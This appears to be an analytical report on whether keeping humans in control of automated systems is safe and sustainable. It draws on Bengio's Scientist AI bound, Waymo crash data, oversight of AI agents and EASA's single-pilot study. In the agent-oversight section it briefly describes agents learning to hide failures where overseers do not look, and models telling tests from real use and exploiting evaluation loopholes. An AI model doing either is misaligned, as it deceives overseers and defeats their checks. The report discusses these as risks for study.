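R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training starts, where each group contains all possible Predictors that fit the training target equally closely. C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

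Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm usually requires many coordinated mistakes. In one example, a mental-health chatbot can gradually harm 100 users only if the guardrail misjudges 100 exchanges with each of them. If 1% of Predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. But a single blind spot, such as failing to recognise growing dependence as harmful, could produce all 10,000 mistakes. Bengio and colleagues present the 10^−20,000 figure only as an illustration, and their theorem does not assume independence.

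Nobody can calculate C or R directly in practice. Testers could show that a claimed value of R is too low by finding many dangerous Predictors, but finding none would not prove that R is small. Aguirre asks for a failure probability and a reason to believe it, and the Scientist AI argument so far provides only a reason.

The design is also unfinished, because it specifies what data labelling must achieve but includes no completed method for doing it. The guarantee does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation, or the safety of agents that people build on the Predictor.

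### Whether such a system could compete

Critics object that a useful AI has to search for information, run experiments and adapt to what it finds, so a system without agency would lose to its rivals. Bengio and colleagues reply that ordinary program code, or a person, can search a database or run a simulation and give the result to the Predictor as further context. A trained component may even choose which tools to use, as long as training rewards it only for better predictions and never for its effects on the world.

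This shows how the system could use tools, but not that customers would prefer it. Bengio and colleagues do not compare it with ordinary agents on speed, price or accuracy, and they leave the design of an agent with tools to later work. Every training record needs a label, so a developer could not start from an existing language model and would have to repeat much of the expense of building one. Bengio and colleagues also forbid training that lets a system learn from the results of its own actions, the method Gwern expects to make agents more intelligent.

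The delay of waiting for a person is easier to avoid, since the surrounding code could act on the Predictor's answers without human approval. But the system as a whole would then be autonomous, even if its Predictor is disinterested. Scientist AI is better described as a way to make AI honest than as a way to keep people in charge of decisions, and a firm could adopt it and still dismiss the people who approve each action.

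### Technologies that people chose to forgo

Under Aguirre's plan and, to a lesser extent, Scientist AI, people would give up something valuable while others might not. Supporters of restraint have looked for historical evidence that this can happen. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* is a retitled version of Korzekwa's review and draws broader lessons from the same three case studies. The organisation's list of such cases summarises them as follows (in human challenge trials, researchers deliberately infect volunteers):

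| Technology | Who held back | Early or notable dates | Main explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering to cool the planet | Large countries and global organisations | 1974, first proposal | Scientists and environmental groups opposed the necessary experiments |
| Nuclear power | Some countries | 1964, cancellation of a US plant; 1987, Italian referendum; 2011, German decision to close its plants | Local opposition grew into national movements, and accidents strengthened it |
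| Human challenge trials | Drug companies and ethics review boards | 1974, US law creating the boards | Boards take the blame for harm but get little credit for benefits |

Social norms seem to matter most, especially when enforceable rules support them. A drug company that secretly infected volunteers with covid would have risked its standing in medicine and perhaps its existence, a far larger penalty than any fine. Norms can also depend on very few people. A taboo discouraged research on geoengineering until the editor of a major climate journal broke it in 2006, and the number of papers rose more than twentyfold within two years.

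Memorable disasters help sustain norms of restraint. Opponents of nuclear power still cite Fukushima, and opponents of challenge trials cite the Tuskegee study, in which US researchers left men with syphilis untreated. It is hard to tell whether such events cause the opposition or merely give opponents examples to cite. Restraint can also perpetuate itself. Critics oppose geoengineering experiments partly because nobody has shown that geoengineering is safe, and that evidence is missing partly because critics have stopped the experiments.

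The restraint was not necessarily wise. A regulator that is blamed for accidents but gets no credit for benefits will tend to refuse good technologies along with bad ones. But such regulators have withstood very large incentives, in some cases for decades, and that finding is useful for AI policy.

AI differs from these technologies in ways that weaken the comparison. The taboo on geoengineering took hold while the field was small, whereas many people have already built careers in AI. Inspectors can recognise a nuclear plant under construction, but may struggle to tell a data centre that trains a dangerous model from one that updates a search engine. Halving the number of reactors roughly halves nuclear waste, but a single powerful AI system might endanger everyone. AI Impacts also expects companies to capture the value of AI more easily than that of geoengineering or nuclear power, which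 would make them more tempted to develop it.

Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, though he says many need much further analysis. In his essay for Verfassungsblog, he notes that states abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had considered or begun. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union also gave up radiological weapons designed to spread "death dust". These weapons cases are better evidence than the neglected sawmills, because each state would have kept any military advantage for itself.

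Critics reply that people abandon many technologies for ordinary technical or economic reasons. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars in the United States to buyers who found petrol cars more masculine and better suited to touring. Weak batteries are a simpler explanation. Economic and cultural causes can be hard to separate, since stronger demand might have funded better batteries. But if electric cars lost because they could not travel far, their decline is little evidence of restraint. Maas accepts that decision-makers dropped some projects because they seemed unworkable, too expensive or redundant. In other cases he finds real concern about risk, treaties or public opinion, and in others political infighting.

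In a later essay, *No True Scotland*, Maas warns against excluding awkward cases until a theory becomes impossible to refute, and recommends learning even from premodern societies. This advice is sensible for someone asking how many paths technology could have taken, but less helpful for predicting whether a company will keep paying people whom a machine could replace. A success rate also can't be calculated from a list of 160 cases that leaves out those where people saw a danger and went ahead anyway.

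Maas doubts that AI resembles the most promising examples of past restraint. Restraint was easier when a technology needed years of work before it made any money, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He judged in 2022 that these conditions were absent or weaker for AI, whose developers can sell useful products at every stage.

Few of the cases in either collection concern autonomy. A country that rejects nuclear power is choosing between sources of electricity, and a ban on challenge trials does not keep people in jobs that cheaper machines could do. Airlines, railways, ports, vehicle makers, hospitals and armed forces have had to decide whether a person or a machine should do the work. A company that removes a pilot or driver keeps what it saves on wages, at least until its rivals do the same.

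## The view that less autonomy is often not safer

People who propose keeping humans in charge usually assume that those humans prevent accidents, so that Δp, the added risk from switching, is positive in the decision rule. Critics answer that someone who watches a machine all day may prevent very few accidents, and that some machines have fewer accidents with nobody at the controls. If the critics are right, a firm that keeps a person in charge is paying for safety it doesn't get, and a law that requires one may lead to more deaths.

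### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about operators of automated systems. As *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarises it, the more a system can do by itself, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it matters most.

Engineers automate the routine part of a job and leave an operator to watch for failures. The operator no longer practises the job, so their skills fade, and their attention drifts because on most days nothing happens. The remaining failures tend to be rare and difficult, so the operator has to take over when the job is hardest, out of practice and with little idea of what the machine has been doing.

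Some invented numbers show how this can make a better machine more dangerous. Suppose that every dangerous mistake causes an accident unless the supervisor catches it:

| Machine's mistakes per million trips | Share the supervisor catches | Accidents with a supervisor | Accidents without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | 100 | 1,000 |
| 500 | 30% | 350 | 500 |
| 10 | 30% | 7 | 10 |

In the second row, the machine makes half as many mistakes as in the first, but accidents more than triple because the supervisor has stopped paying attention. In the third row, the machine is so reliable that an inattentive supervisor makes little difference. The supervisor still prevents three accidents per million trips, but would do more harm than good if they caused more than three, for instance by grabbing the wheel when the machine was right.

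The irony suggests that automation is riskiest when a machine works well enough that people stop watching it but still needs supervision. It is therefore not an argument against automation in general.

### Why Google gave up on supervised driving

Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo, reached this stage in about 2012. It had software that could drive on freeways, and it lent Lexus cars to employees from outside the project for their commutes. Waymo's *Why we’re aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015) describes the trial. The volunteers drove to the freeway, merged, settled into a lane and switched the system on. They had promised in writing to pay attention all the time and be ready to take over at any moment, and they knew a camera was filming them.

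The employees who tested the system liked it. One woman found she had the energy to exercise and cook dinner after work. But the cameras recorded a man turning round to search the back seat for his laptop so he could charge his phone while the car was travelling at 65 mph. Business Insider, which dates the project, then called AutoPilot, to 2013, reports that another employee fell asleep at around 55 mph. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, told reporters in 2017 that the footage was "pretty scary" and that drivers found it hard to take over because they had "lost contextual awareness". Arab News' *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* reports that, a couple of days after the employee fell asleep, the company chose to work only on cars that need no human help.

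A driver woken by an alarm still needs time to understand the traffic around them. Waymo cites a Virginia Tech Transportation Institute study in which drivers needed five to eight seconds to safely regain control from a semi-autonomous system. At 65 mph, a car covers about 480 to 760 feet in that time. Waymo also cites a 2015 federal study in which the slowest drivers took 17 seconds to respond to an alert and take the wheel. At highway speed, a car travels more than a quarter of a mile in that time.

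Nobody compared the crash rate of the volunteers in Google's trial with that of ordinary commuters, and the published account consists of a few striking incidents. Google also had another reason to aim for full autonomy, since a car that needs no driver can carry people who are unable to drive. But the volunteers had clear instructions and knew that their employer was watching, so ordinary customers would probably be no more careful. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, describes the same weakness in the driver-assistance systems now on sale. According to its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the monotony of supervision can make drivers less attentive, and many of them trust the technology too much.

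Trained supervisors can fail in the same way. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 had a safety driver at the wheel, and she had been looking at her phone.

Google dropped the less autonomous product and spent years developing a more autonomous one, which was the opposite of restraint. Some carmakers kept selling systems that a driver has to supervise, so the industry did not agree on how to respond to the danger.

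### How safe the driverless cars have been

The newest peer-reviewed comparison of Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers is Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which comes from Waymo's own research programme. It covers 56.7 million miles without a driver, up to January 2025, and matches the cars with human drivers by location, type of road and type of vehicle. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes that injured someone, seriously injured someone or set off an airbag. The largest reduction was at intersections, where injury crashes between vehicles were 96% less common. None of the eleven types of crash studied was significantly more common.

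An independent study for IIHS, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), reached a similar result. It used the reports that companies must file with the US government about crashes of automated vehicles. In the years it covers, 2021 to 2024, companies had to report even trivial contact, whereas people often don't tell the police about a scraped bumper. So the researchers read each crash description and counted only the crashes for which they judged a reasonable person would have called the police.

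Waymo also publishes regular updates on its website. The insurance figures below come from *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), which summarises research on claims against Waymo.

| Source | Miles without a driver | Outcome | Waymo compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million, 2021 to 2024 | Crashes worth reporting to the police | 68% fewer |
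| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million, 2021 to 2024 | Crashes with an injury | 81% fewer |
| Waymo | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | Crashes with an injury | 82% fewer |
| Waymo | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | Crashes with a serious injury or death | 95% fewer |
| *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* | 25.3 million | Insurance claims for injury | 92% fewer |

The exact percentages depend heavily on which human drivers Waymo's cars are compared with. For San Francisco, Waymo assumes that people have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure, from Teoh and colleagues, is 1.27. Waymo weights its figure towards the parts of the city where its cars drive most and adds an allowance for unreported crashes. The IIHS figure covers the whole urban region, including Oakland, and makes no such allowance. Waymo's own rate in the city is 0.67, about half the lower figure, so its cars have fewer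 injury crashes per mile than human drivers on either estimate, though the size of the advantage varies.

Empty cars account for part of the difference in injuries, since they have no occupants to injure. Jang (*Where ADS Crashes Differ*, 2026) found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty vehicle. Among the more severe crashes, someone was injured in 28% of the driverless ones and 66% of the human ones. The driverless figure rises to 44% when the car had passengers, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. This doesn't affect the 68% reduction in the table, which counts crashes whether or not anyone was hurt.

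Fatal crashes are too rare for the IIHS study to show whether driverless cars have fewer of them than human drivers. It found none in 50 million driverless miles, but human drivers would have had only about one over that distance. By the rule of thumb given earlier for trials without failures, the cars would have to drive about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that their rate was below the human one. Waymo has driven twice that far, but its published totals combine deaths with serious injuries.

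The comparisons by IIHS and Waymo also leave out freeways, which is where Google's employees lost concentration. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways. *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that the company issued two recalls days later, over closed freeway lanes and manual traffic control. A machine can have a much better average than people and still make mistakes that few people would. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) describes a federal inquiry, opened earlier that month, into 2,895 of the company's vehicles. Breaking the rules around a school bus is dangerous even if no child is crossing, but it doesn't add to a crash count.

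Even so, there is strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers on the same city streets, so Δp appears to be negative for that job. But the benchmark includes drunk, tired and reckless drivers, and as Teoh and colleagues point out, comparing a machine with how people actually drive is different from comparing it with how well a person could drive. Waymo's cars also have some human help, because staff can assist them remotely.

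None of these studies measures how a supervisor in the driver's seat would affect safety. Of Waymo's 89 crashes serious enough to report to the police, 64 happened with no driver in the car and 25 under supervision. Nobody outside the company can calculate a crash rate for the supervised cars, because Waymo publishes only its driverless mileage.

### People who oversee AI agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that Bainbridge's irony applies more strongly to AI agents. They write that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that using and supervising an agent weakens the abilities needed to supervise it.

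Someone who uses an agent to write software wants the software finished, but also has to approve the agent's actions, judge them as an expert would, keep track of a long plan and foresee what could go wrong. The agent produces plans, reasoning and commands faster than anyone can read them, and keeps asking for permission to continue. Users end up approving without looking, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong, makes this worse. Experienced developers take shortcuts too, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan describes, or that code is correct if it passes its tests.

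Careless supervision could also make the agents themselves harder to supervise. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign of success and train later versions on it. If tired users approve whatever has a confident, easily skimmed summary, training will reward agents for writing such summaries. An agent that could predict which details its overseer never checks could hide its failures there.

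Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a risk and do not claim to have observed it. Much of their evidence about agents consists of users' own accounts and early studies, including one that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. This evidence does not establish an accident rate. None of the findings they cite compares the harm done by agents with and without an overseer, so the paper gives good reasons to doubt human oversight but does not show how much harm it fails to prevent.

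They want to repair oversight, not abandon it, and propose changes for both the developers of agents and the organisations that use them:

- Users record their own decision before they see the agent's recommendation.
- The agent groups related actions for review, and software checks whatever needs no human judgement.
- Managers plant known errors in the agent's output. A reviewer who misses them takes a break, moves to other work or retrains.
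- Reviewers regularly do the underlying job without AI, so that they can still recognise bad work.
- Nobody reviews output that they would benefit from approving, and managers drop targets that reward fast approvals.

Some of these measures have drawbacks, according to the paper itself. Tracking how carefully people review is a form of workplace surveillance, and employers could use the data to judge performance. Early evidence also suggests that users may dislike systems designed to stop them relying too much on AI.

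The remedies also cost money. Practice sessions take up paid hours, and reviewing a decision carefully takes longer than clicking to approve it. These costs raise s in the decision rule, the saving from removing the person. A firm that keeps someone only because the law requires it has an incentive to choose the cheapest form of supervision, which is also the least useful. The European Union's AI Act requires overseers of high-risk systems to stay alert to automation bias, but Mitchell and colleagues complain that such rules barely address whether people can realistically do so.

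One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent asks for permission to act, often in the middle of a plan. Another objection is that better-trained agents will make supervision unnecessary. But developers train agents partly on human ratings, and people tend to give high ratings to fluent, agreeable answers that discourage scrutiny.

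An organisation that stops having people watch its agents at work can't count on even thorough testing before release to have found every danger. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, reliable testing has become harder because models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Human oversight therefore has limits during testing as well.

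### Doing the work instead of watching it

Supporters of restraint can accept most of this evidence and still keep their conclusion. Google's commuters and the users who click "approve" both watch while the machine does the work. Bainbridge's mechanism requires a person who has stopped practising. A driver who steers the whole way, with automatic emergency braking as a backup, practises on every trip, while the machine monitors for rare emergencies without its attention lapsing. Mitchell and colleagues themselves attribute the loss of awareness to operators' shift from active participants to passive processors of information, and asking people to decide before they see the agent's answer is a way to make them active again.

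The insurance research offers a rough check on this. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general. Compared with drivers of the newest cars, which have modern driver-assistance features, it had 86% and 90% fewer. These figures imply that drivers of the newest cars had roughly 15% fewer property claims and 20% fewer injury claims than drivers in general. Some of that difference may be due to who buys new cars, and the figures don't separate features that back up a driver from those that take over the steering. But they fit the idea that a machine can make an active driver safer.

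They also show the limits of the reply, because the driverless cars still had far fewer claims than the human drivers with the best equipment. On the streets where Waymo operates, keeping a person at the wheel looks more dangerous, even if that person does all the driving.

An active role may not protect people's skills either if they leave the thinking to the machine. The essay writers were using a tool of the kind that many safety proposals recommend, not supervising an agent, and early evidence suggests that they relied on it for part of their thinking. A doctor who reads the AI's diagnosis before examining the patient could come to rely on it in the same way, even though she signs every prescription. Her signature matters less than whether she could still reach a diagnosis alone and whether she sometimes disagrees with the AI's.

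A person who does the work accounts for far more of the time than one who only approves it, so by Gwern's argument about delay, a firm gains more from removing the active role. The kind of human control most likely to improve safety is therefore under the most competitive pressure, while token supervision adds so little delay that firms can keep it.

### A measurement that would settle it

To settle whether less autonomy is safer in any industry, researchers would need to compare the harm done per mile, flight or patient when a person does the work with a machine's help, when a machine does it under a person's supervision, and when a machine does it alone, all under the same conditions. Comparing driverless metros with older lines that have drivers, for example, would mix the effect of the driver with that of newer tracks and stations. Assigning the arrangements at random would solve this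 problem. The trial would also have to run long enough for the supervisors' skills and attention to decline, because early results would make supervision look safer than it is over time.

Teoh and colleagues recommend part of this. They want US regulators to make every company report its mileage by month and place, with driverless and supervised miles listed separately. Companies choose where to use supervisors, often on new routes or with new software, so these figures would not allow a fair comparison between driverless and supervised driving. But researchers could at least use them to convert Waymo's 25 supervised crashes into a rate per mile.

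Where accidents are too rare to count, an employer can plant failures, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest for AI agents and as flight simulators allow for pilots. If the machine makes f dangerous mistakes per million trips, the supervisor catches a share c of them, and the supervisor's own mistaken interventions cause g accidents, then the supervisor makes the system safer only if

c × f > g

An employer who plants 100 failures could estimate a c of 90% to within about six percentage points. To estimate g, the employer needs separate trials in which the machine is right and the supervisor can overrule it.

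## Airliners: who must prove that one pilot is safe enough

Aircraft makers have asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to let one of an airliner's two pilots sleep during the cruise. EASA applied an equivalence test, which required the makers to prove that the new arrangement would be at least as safe as the current one. A US rule on train crews contains a similar test. In the 1980s, however, airlines removed the flight engineer, the third member of the cockpit crew, over the objections of pilots' unions. Comparing that change with the makers' request helps show how much of today's restraint comes from the burden of proof.

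### The two proposals

EASA's current rules require two pilots on duty in every commercial jet and in any other commercial aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. Only turboprops with nine seats or fewer may fly with one pilot at night or on instruments.

Under the more modest proposal, extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot would fly alone for two to two and a half hours of the cruise while the other slept. The autopilot would stay on throughout, and the lone pilot would wake the other if anything complicated happened. According to AVweb's *Proposal Launched For Single-Pilot Airline Ops During Cruise Flight Phase*, Airbus and the business-jet maker Dassault Aviation wanted to allow solo flying only during cruise, and only by pilots who met higher health and experience standards. Reuters reported in 2021 that Cathay Pacific was working with Airbus to begin such flights in the A350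 in 2025. Some airlines still back the idea, according to *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*, a December 2026 press release from the International Transport Workers' Federation.

The more ambitious proposal, single-pilot operations, would put one pilot in the cockpit from take-off to landing. Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs*, considered four ways to do it:

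- Fly today's airliners with one pilot, as some small aircraft already do. They rejected this because regulators accept a lower level of safety for small aircraft.
- Carry a backup, such as a flight attendant who can also land the aircraft. The backup would need regular practice, and a cargo airline would have to put an extra person on board.
- Replace the second pilot with automation.
- Replace the second pilot with an operator on the ground. One operator per aircraft would bring no benefit, so each would have to watch several flights over a secure and reliable data link.

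If the only pilot collapses and nobody else can take over at once, the aircraft must be able to fly itself, choose an airport and land there. On a normal flight, the pilot would mostly watch the aircraft fly and occasionally have to make a sudden decision, which is close to the job that Google's commuters did badly.

### What airlines would save

Long flights carry three or four pilots so they can take turns resting. AVweb reports that the cruise proposal would let airlines operate some of these flights with only two.

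But this saving depends on regulators also extending the hours that pilots may work. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, expected no economic benefit without that change and found no sign that regulators planned it. Under the present limits, an airline would pay for new automation, procedures and training and get nothing back. *Extended Minimum Crew Operations*, a 2025 paper from the international federations of pilots, transport workers and air traffic controllers (IFALPA, ITF and IFATCA), also predicts higher costs, though these federations have an interest in protecting their members' jobs.

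Neither document gives a monetary figure for the change. The best-known figure comes from the bank UBS, which estimated in 2017 that aircraft with no pilots could save the industry more than $35 billion a year. That is far too high for a proposal that removes only one or two pilots from the longest flights. In the decision rule, s is negative for the cruise proposal today but could become large if working hours changed.

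### How the study tested the cruise proposal

The Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre led a study of both proposals, commissioned by EASA, from 2022 to 2025. The researchers reviewed the literature, interviewed manufacturers, surveyed European pilots and ran two simulator experiments. In an A320 simulator, they studied fatigue, boredom and sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking. In an A350 simulator, lone pilots handled normal flights, complex system failures and medical emergencies in the cabin. The researchers then went through a list of situations, from a routine radio call to a fire, and asked what would change with only one pilot at the controls.

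Incapacitation was the hardest problem. Pilots collapse completely less than once in a million flight hours, but milder impairment may be common. In a survey with 6,300 respondents, pilots reported noticing such impairment in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours. At that rate, it would affect roughly one in 200 periods in which a pilot flies alone for two and a half hours. This estimate is rough because the survey did not define impairment and the answers probably include ordinary exhaustion.

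In an older simulation, a fellow pilot took 90 seconds on average to notice subtle incapacitation. The researchers found no instrument that could match a colleague, who can see sweating or odd inputs and ask questions. Pilots would probably refuse to wear body sensors. Cabin crew could look in every 15 minutes, but they might miss subtle signs, and cargo flights have no cabin crew.

Accident records from the United States show that a second pilot can save lives. Between 1980 and 1989, pilots became incapacitated 32 times on charter and similar flights, and 32 people died, all on flights with a single pilot. On scheduled airliners it happened 51 times, and the other pilot landed safely every time. The contrast would be weaker today because some small aircraft can now land themselves.

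A pilot who has been asleep is slow to take over. Sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking, can last up to 35 minutes, and most pilots in the A350 experiment found it hard to stay out of decisions for a fixed recovery period. If the cabin loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a sleeping pilot has 15 to 30 seconds to wake up, understand the problem and put on a mask before losing the ability to act. The pilot at the controls may also be struggling to stay awake. In the A320 experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep.

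Nobody checks a lone pilot's decisions either. One pilot dealing with a medical emergency chose the wrong airport to divert to, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the other pilot came back. The study also raised the problem of toilet breaks. Healthy pilots go a little over two hours between them, about as long as the solo period, and the lone pilot has to stay strapped in.

Some results favoured the proposal. Lone pilots in the A320 simulator rated their workload as comfortable or lower, and crews handled an engine fire just as well after a solo period as without one. But few crews took part, and the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began.

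### What inconclusive evidence decided

Rutten, Zon and Roelen concluded that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated", which is a weaker claim than saying that one pilot is more dangerous. The manufacturers had said that their future aircraft would monitor the pilot and help with briefings and failures, but they gave the researchers no details of how. The researchers therefore could not estimate how well these systems would work, and the missing information counted against the manufacturers.

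Whether solo cruising counts as safe enough can depend on who has the burden of proof. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that the evidence suggested solo cruising would cause 0.8 to 1.5 times as many accidents as flying with two pilots. The manufacturers would fail an equivalence test because they couldn't rule out an increase. They would win on the same evidence if opponents had to prove that solo cruising was more dangerous.

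The test also does not count the money saved. Under Hand's formula, an airline that saved enough could reasonably accept a small extra risk, but an equivalence test rules out that risk however much the airline saves. Gwern's argument that s grows as machines improve therefore does not directly weaken the test. Airlines that want the money have to make the new system safer or persuade governments to change the test, and the restraint ends if they succeed at either.

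Regulators make exceptions to the principle. European rules let one pilot nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes while the other flies, and the napping pilot then has 20 minutes to recover. In effect, regulators accept a short period with one alert pilot because two tired pilots could be worse.

### Where the matter stands in late 2026

EASA originally aimed to enable solo cruising, provided it was as safe as flying with two pilots, according to *ToR RMT.0739 Issue 1*, the document that set up its rulemaking. In January 2025, it moved its target date for a decision from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). After the study ended that June, EASA said it would concentrate on a "smart cockpit" for two-pilot flights that would reduce workload, detect drowsy or incapacitated pilots and deal with security threats. EASA will consider smaller crews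 only after data from normal two-pilot flights show that this technology improves safety.

Even that work is now paused. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) lists the rulemaking on smart cockpits as "on hold" and the study as completed. In *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe*, Dubois expects that projects such as Airbus's Dragonfly, which develops advanced cockpit automation, may stay at the research stage for some years. EASA is still writing rules for AI in aviation, starting with systems that assist people or work alongside them. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that the agency also intends to cover more autonomous systems.

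US rules also require at least two pilots on an airliner, and in September 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ended a 40-year-old exemption that had let one pilot fly Cessna Citation 500-series business jets. Comoglio (2026), in *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*, puts the number affected at about 1,250. These are older designs without the automation Airbus has in mind, so the decision is only weak evidence of how the FAA would treat a new airliner.

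The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets worldwide standards, has not moved to allow solo cruising either. The unions' federations presented their case to its Assembly in 2025 in an information paper, which does not ask for a decision. *RCO Update* (2025), from the US pilots' union, the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), warned that the pressure to reduce crews had not ended, despite EASA's change of direction.

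### How airlines removed the flight engineer

The flight engineer managed the engines, fuel, electricity and cabin pressure from a panel behind the pilots. Until 1965, US rules required a flight engineer on any airliner heavier than 80,000 pounds. The FAA then replaced the weight limit with a workload standard, which required a crew large enough to operate the aircraft safely. Smaller jets such as the Douglas DC-9 and the Boeing 737 entered service in the 1960s with two-pilot cockpits, although at some airlines, including United, the union bargained for a third pilot on the 737.

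By the late 1970s, automatic systems and electronic displays could take over most of the flight engineer's work on larger aircraft too. Airbus and Boeing were developing the A310, 757 and 767, and in 1980 the FAA approved the DC-9-80, a longer DC-9, for two pilots. ALPA objected that a third person shared the workload and helped look out for other aircraft. It threatened to stop work across the country in March 1981.

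The Reagan administration responded by appointing a three-member task force under John McLucas, a former head of the FAA, and ALPA agreed to accept its findings. The task force took evidence from pilots, airlines and manufacturers, examined how the FAA had approved the DC-9-80, and compared the safety records of jets with two-person and three-person crews. In July 1981 it concluded that two pilots could safely fly the DC-9-80 and the new generation of airliners, and that safety did not justify a third crew member.

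Boeing, which had designed the 767 with a flight engineer's station, then converted about thirty aircraft it had already built to two-pilot cockpits. Ansett, an Australian airline, was the only airline to take the 767 with a three-person cockpit, after pressure from its unions. A strong union could therefore preserve the flight engineer's job at one airline, but it could not stop the change elsewhere.

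ALPA's resistance failed partly because its own members had been flying DC-9s in pairs since the 1960s, which made it hard to argue that two pilots were unsafe. Its promise to accept the findings then made further opposition difficult. US airlines had also been competing more freely on fares since deregulation in 1978, and both Boeing and Airbus could offer them aircraft that saved one crew member's salary.

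### Why the two cases ended differently

| | Removing the flight engineer | Leaving one pilot alone in cruise |
|---|---|---|
| Work of the person removed | Managing the aircraft's systems | Checking the other pilot and taking over in an emergency |
| Operating record | More than fifteen years of smaller two-crew jets | Small single-pilot aircraft, built to a lower safety standard, and short naps on airliners |
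| Safety standard | Two people can manage the workload safely | One pilot is as safe as two |
| Who lost if the evidence was inconclusive | The union | The manufacturers |
| Unions | Opposed | Opposed |
| Outcome | Airlines removed the job | Two pilots remain |

Union opposition alone cannot explain the difference, because the unions fought both changes. They may be stronger now, since the campaign for two pilots is international and cabin crew, ground staff and air traffic controllers support it. They certainly affected how EASA handled its study. In *Final Report on Stakeholder Engagement*, Ferraiuolo (2025) reports that the subject was sensitive for unions and professional associations. EASA asked the researchers to stop promoting their website and kept them away from public conferences.

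Union influence on the result is harder to show. The survey relied on pilots, who have an interest in keeping two pilots in the cockpit, and the simulator crews also knew what was at stake. But Airbus, Dassault and Embraer were also in the study's consultation group and had a strong incentive to supply evidence for their designs. The missing details about those designs would have been a problem even if every pilot had supported the proposal.

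Passengers have had little chance to affect either decision. In a 2017 UBS survey of about 8,000 people, 54% said they were unlikely to take a flight without a pilot, and 17% said they were likely to. These answers don't show whether people would object to one pilot sleeping, and no airline yet sells either kind of flight. Fear of losing passengers might hold airlines back later, but it did not determine what EASA's researchers found.

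Worldwide acceptance matters more for solo cruising than it did for removing the flight engineer. The savings would come on long flights, which mostly cross borders, and the Chicago Convention obliges countries to recognise each other's certificates only if these meet ICAO's minimum standards. An airline with European permission might therefore be unable to use it on a route to New York. In the 1980s, by contrast, two-crew airliners spread around the world within a few years. The solo-cruising proposal failed in Europe before any other country had to respond, so this obstacle remains untested.

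The equivalence test is the most direct explanation of the result in Europe, though two cases that differ in so many ways can't prove it. The main rival explanation is that the work was harder to automate. Engineers could build a machine to manage fuel and electricity, but nobody has yet built one that notices a confused colleague, so solo cruising might have failed even under the 1981 standard. The test ensured that the manufacturers' unproven promises could not settle the matter in their favour.

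### Whether the test asks for impossible proof

One objection is that the test amounts to a ban, because only flights with one pilot can show how safe such flights are, and the test forbids them. Accidents are also so rare that even a large trial would be too small. If two-pilot airliners had one fatal accident in five million flights, solo cruising would need about 15 million flights without a fatal accident to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. In their paper, the unions note that no data exist on the effects of working alone for long periods, and they doubt that anyone could collect or validate such data.

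EASA's plan offers a partial answer that doesn't require waiting for a crash. If airlines install a drowsiness monitor while both pilots are still at work, the second pilot is both a safeguard and a standard of comparison. Engineers can count how often the monitor raises the alarm before the second pilot does and how often it misses drowsiness. Simulators can reproduce rare emergencies.

A trial with a second pilot in the next seat would not show how people behave after months of working alone, because a pilot with a colleague there is less likely to become bored or fall asleep. The naps pilots already take in the cockpit offer some evidence, since the other pilot flies alone, but these periods are shorter. Regulators could lengthen solo periods in stages, much as the DC-9 and 737 built up a record of flying without flight engineers before larger aircraft did the same. But at each stage someone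 would have to accept a risk that nobody had yet measured, which a strict equivalence test does not permit.

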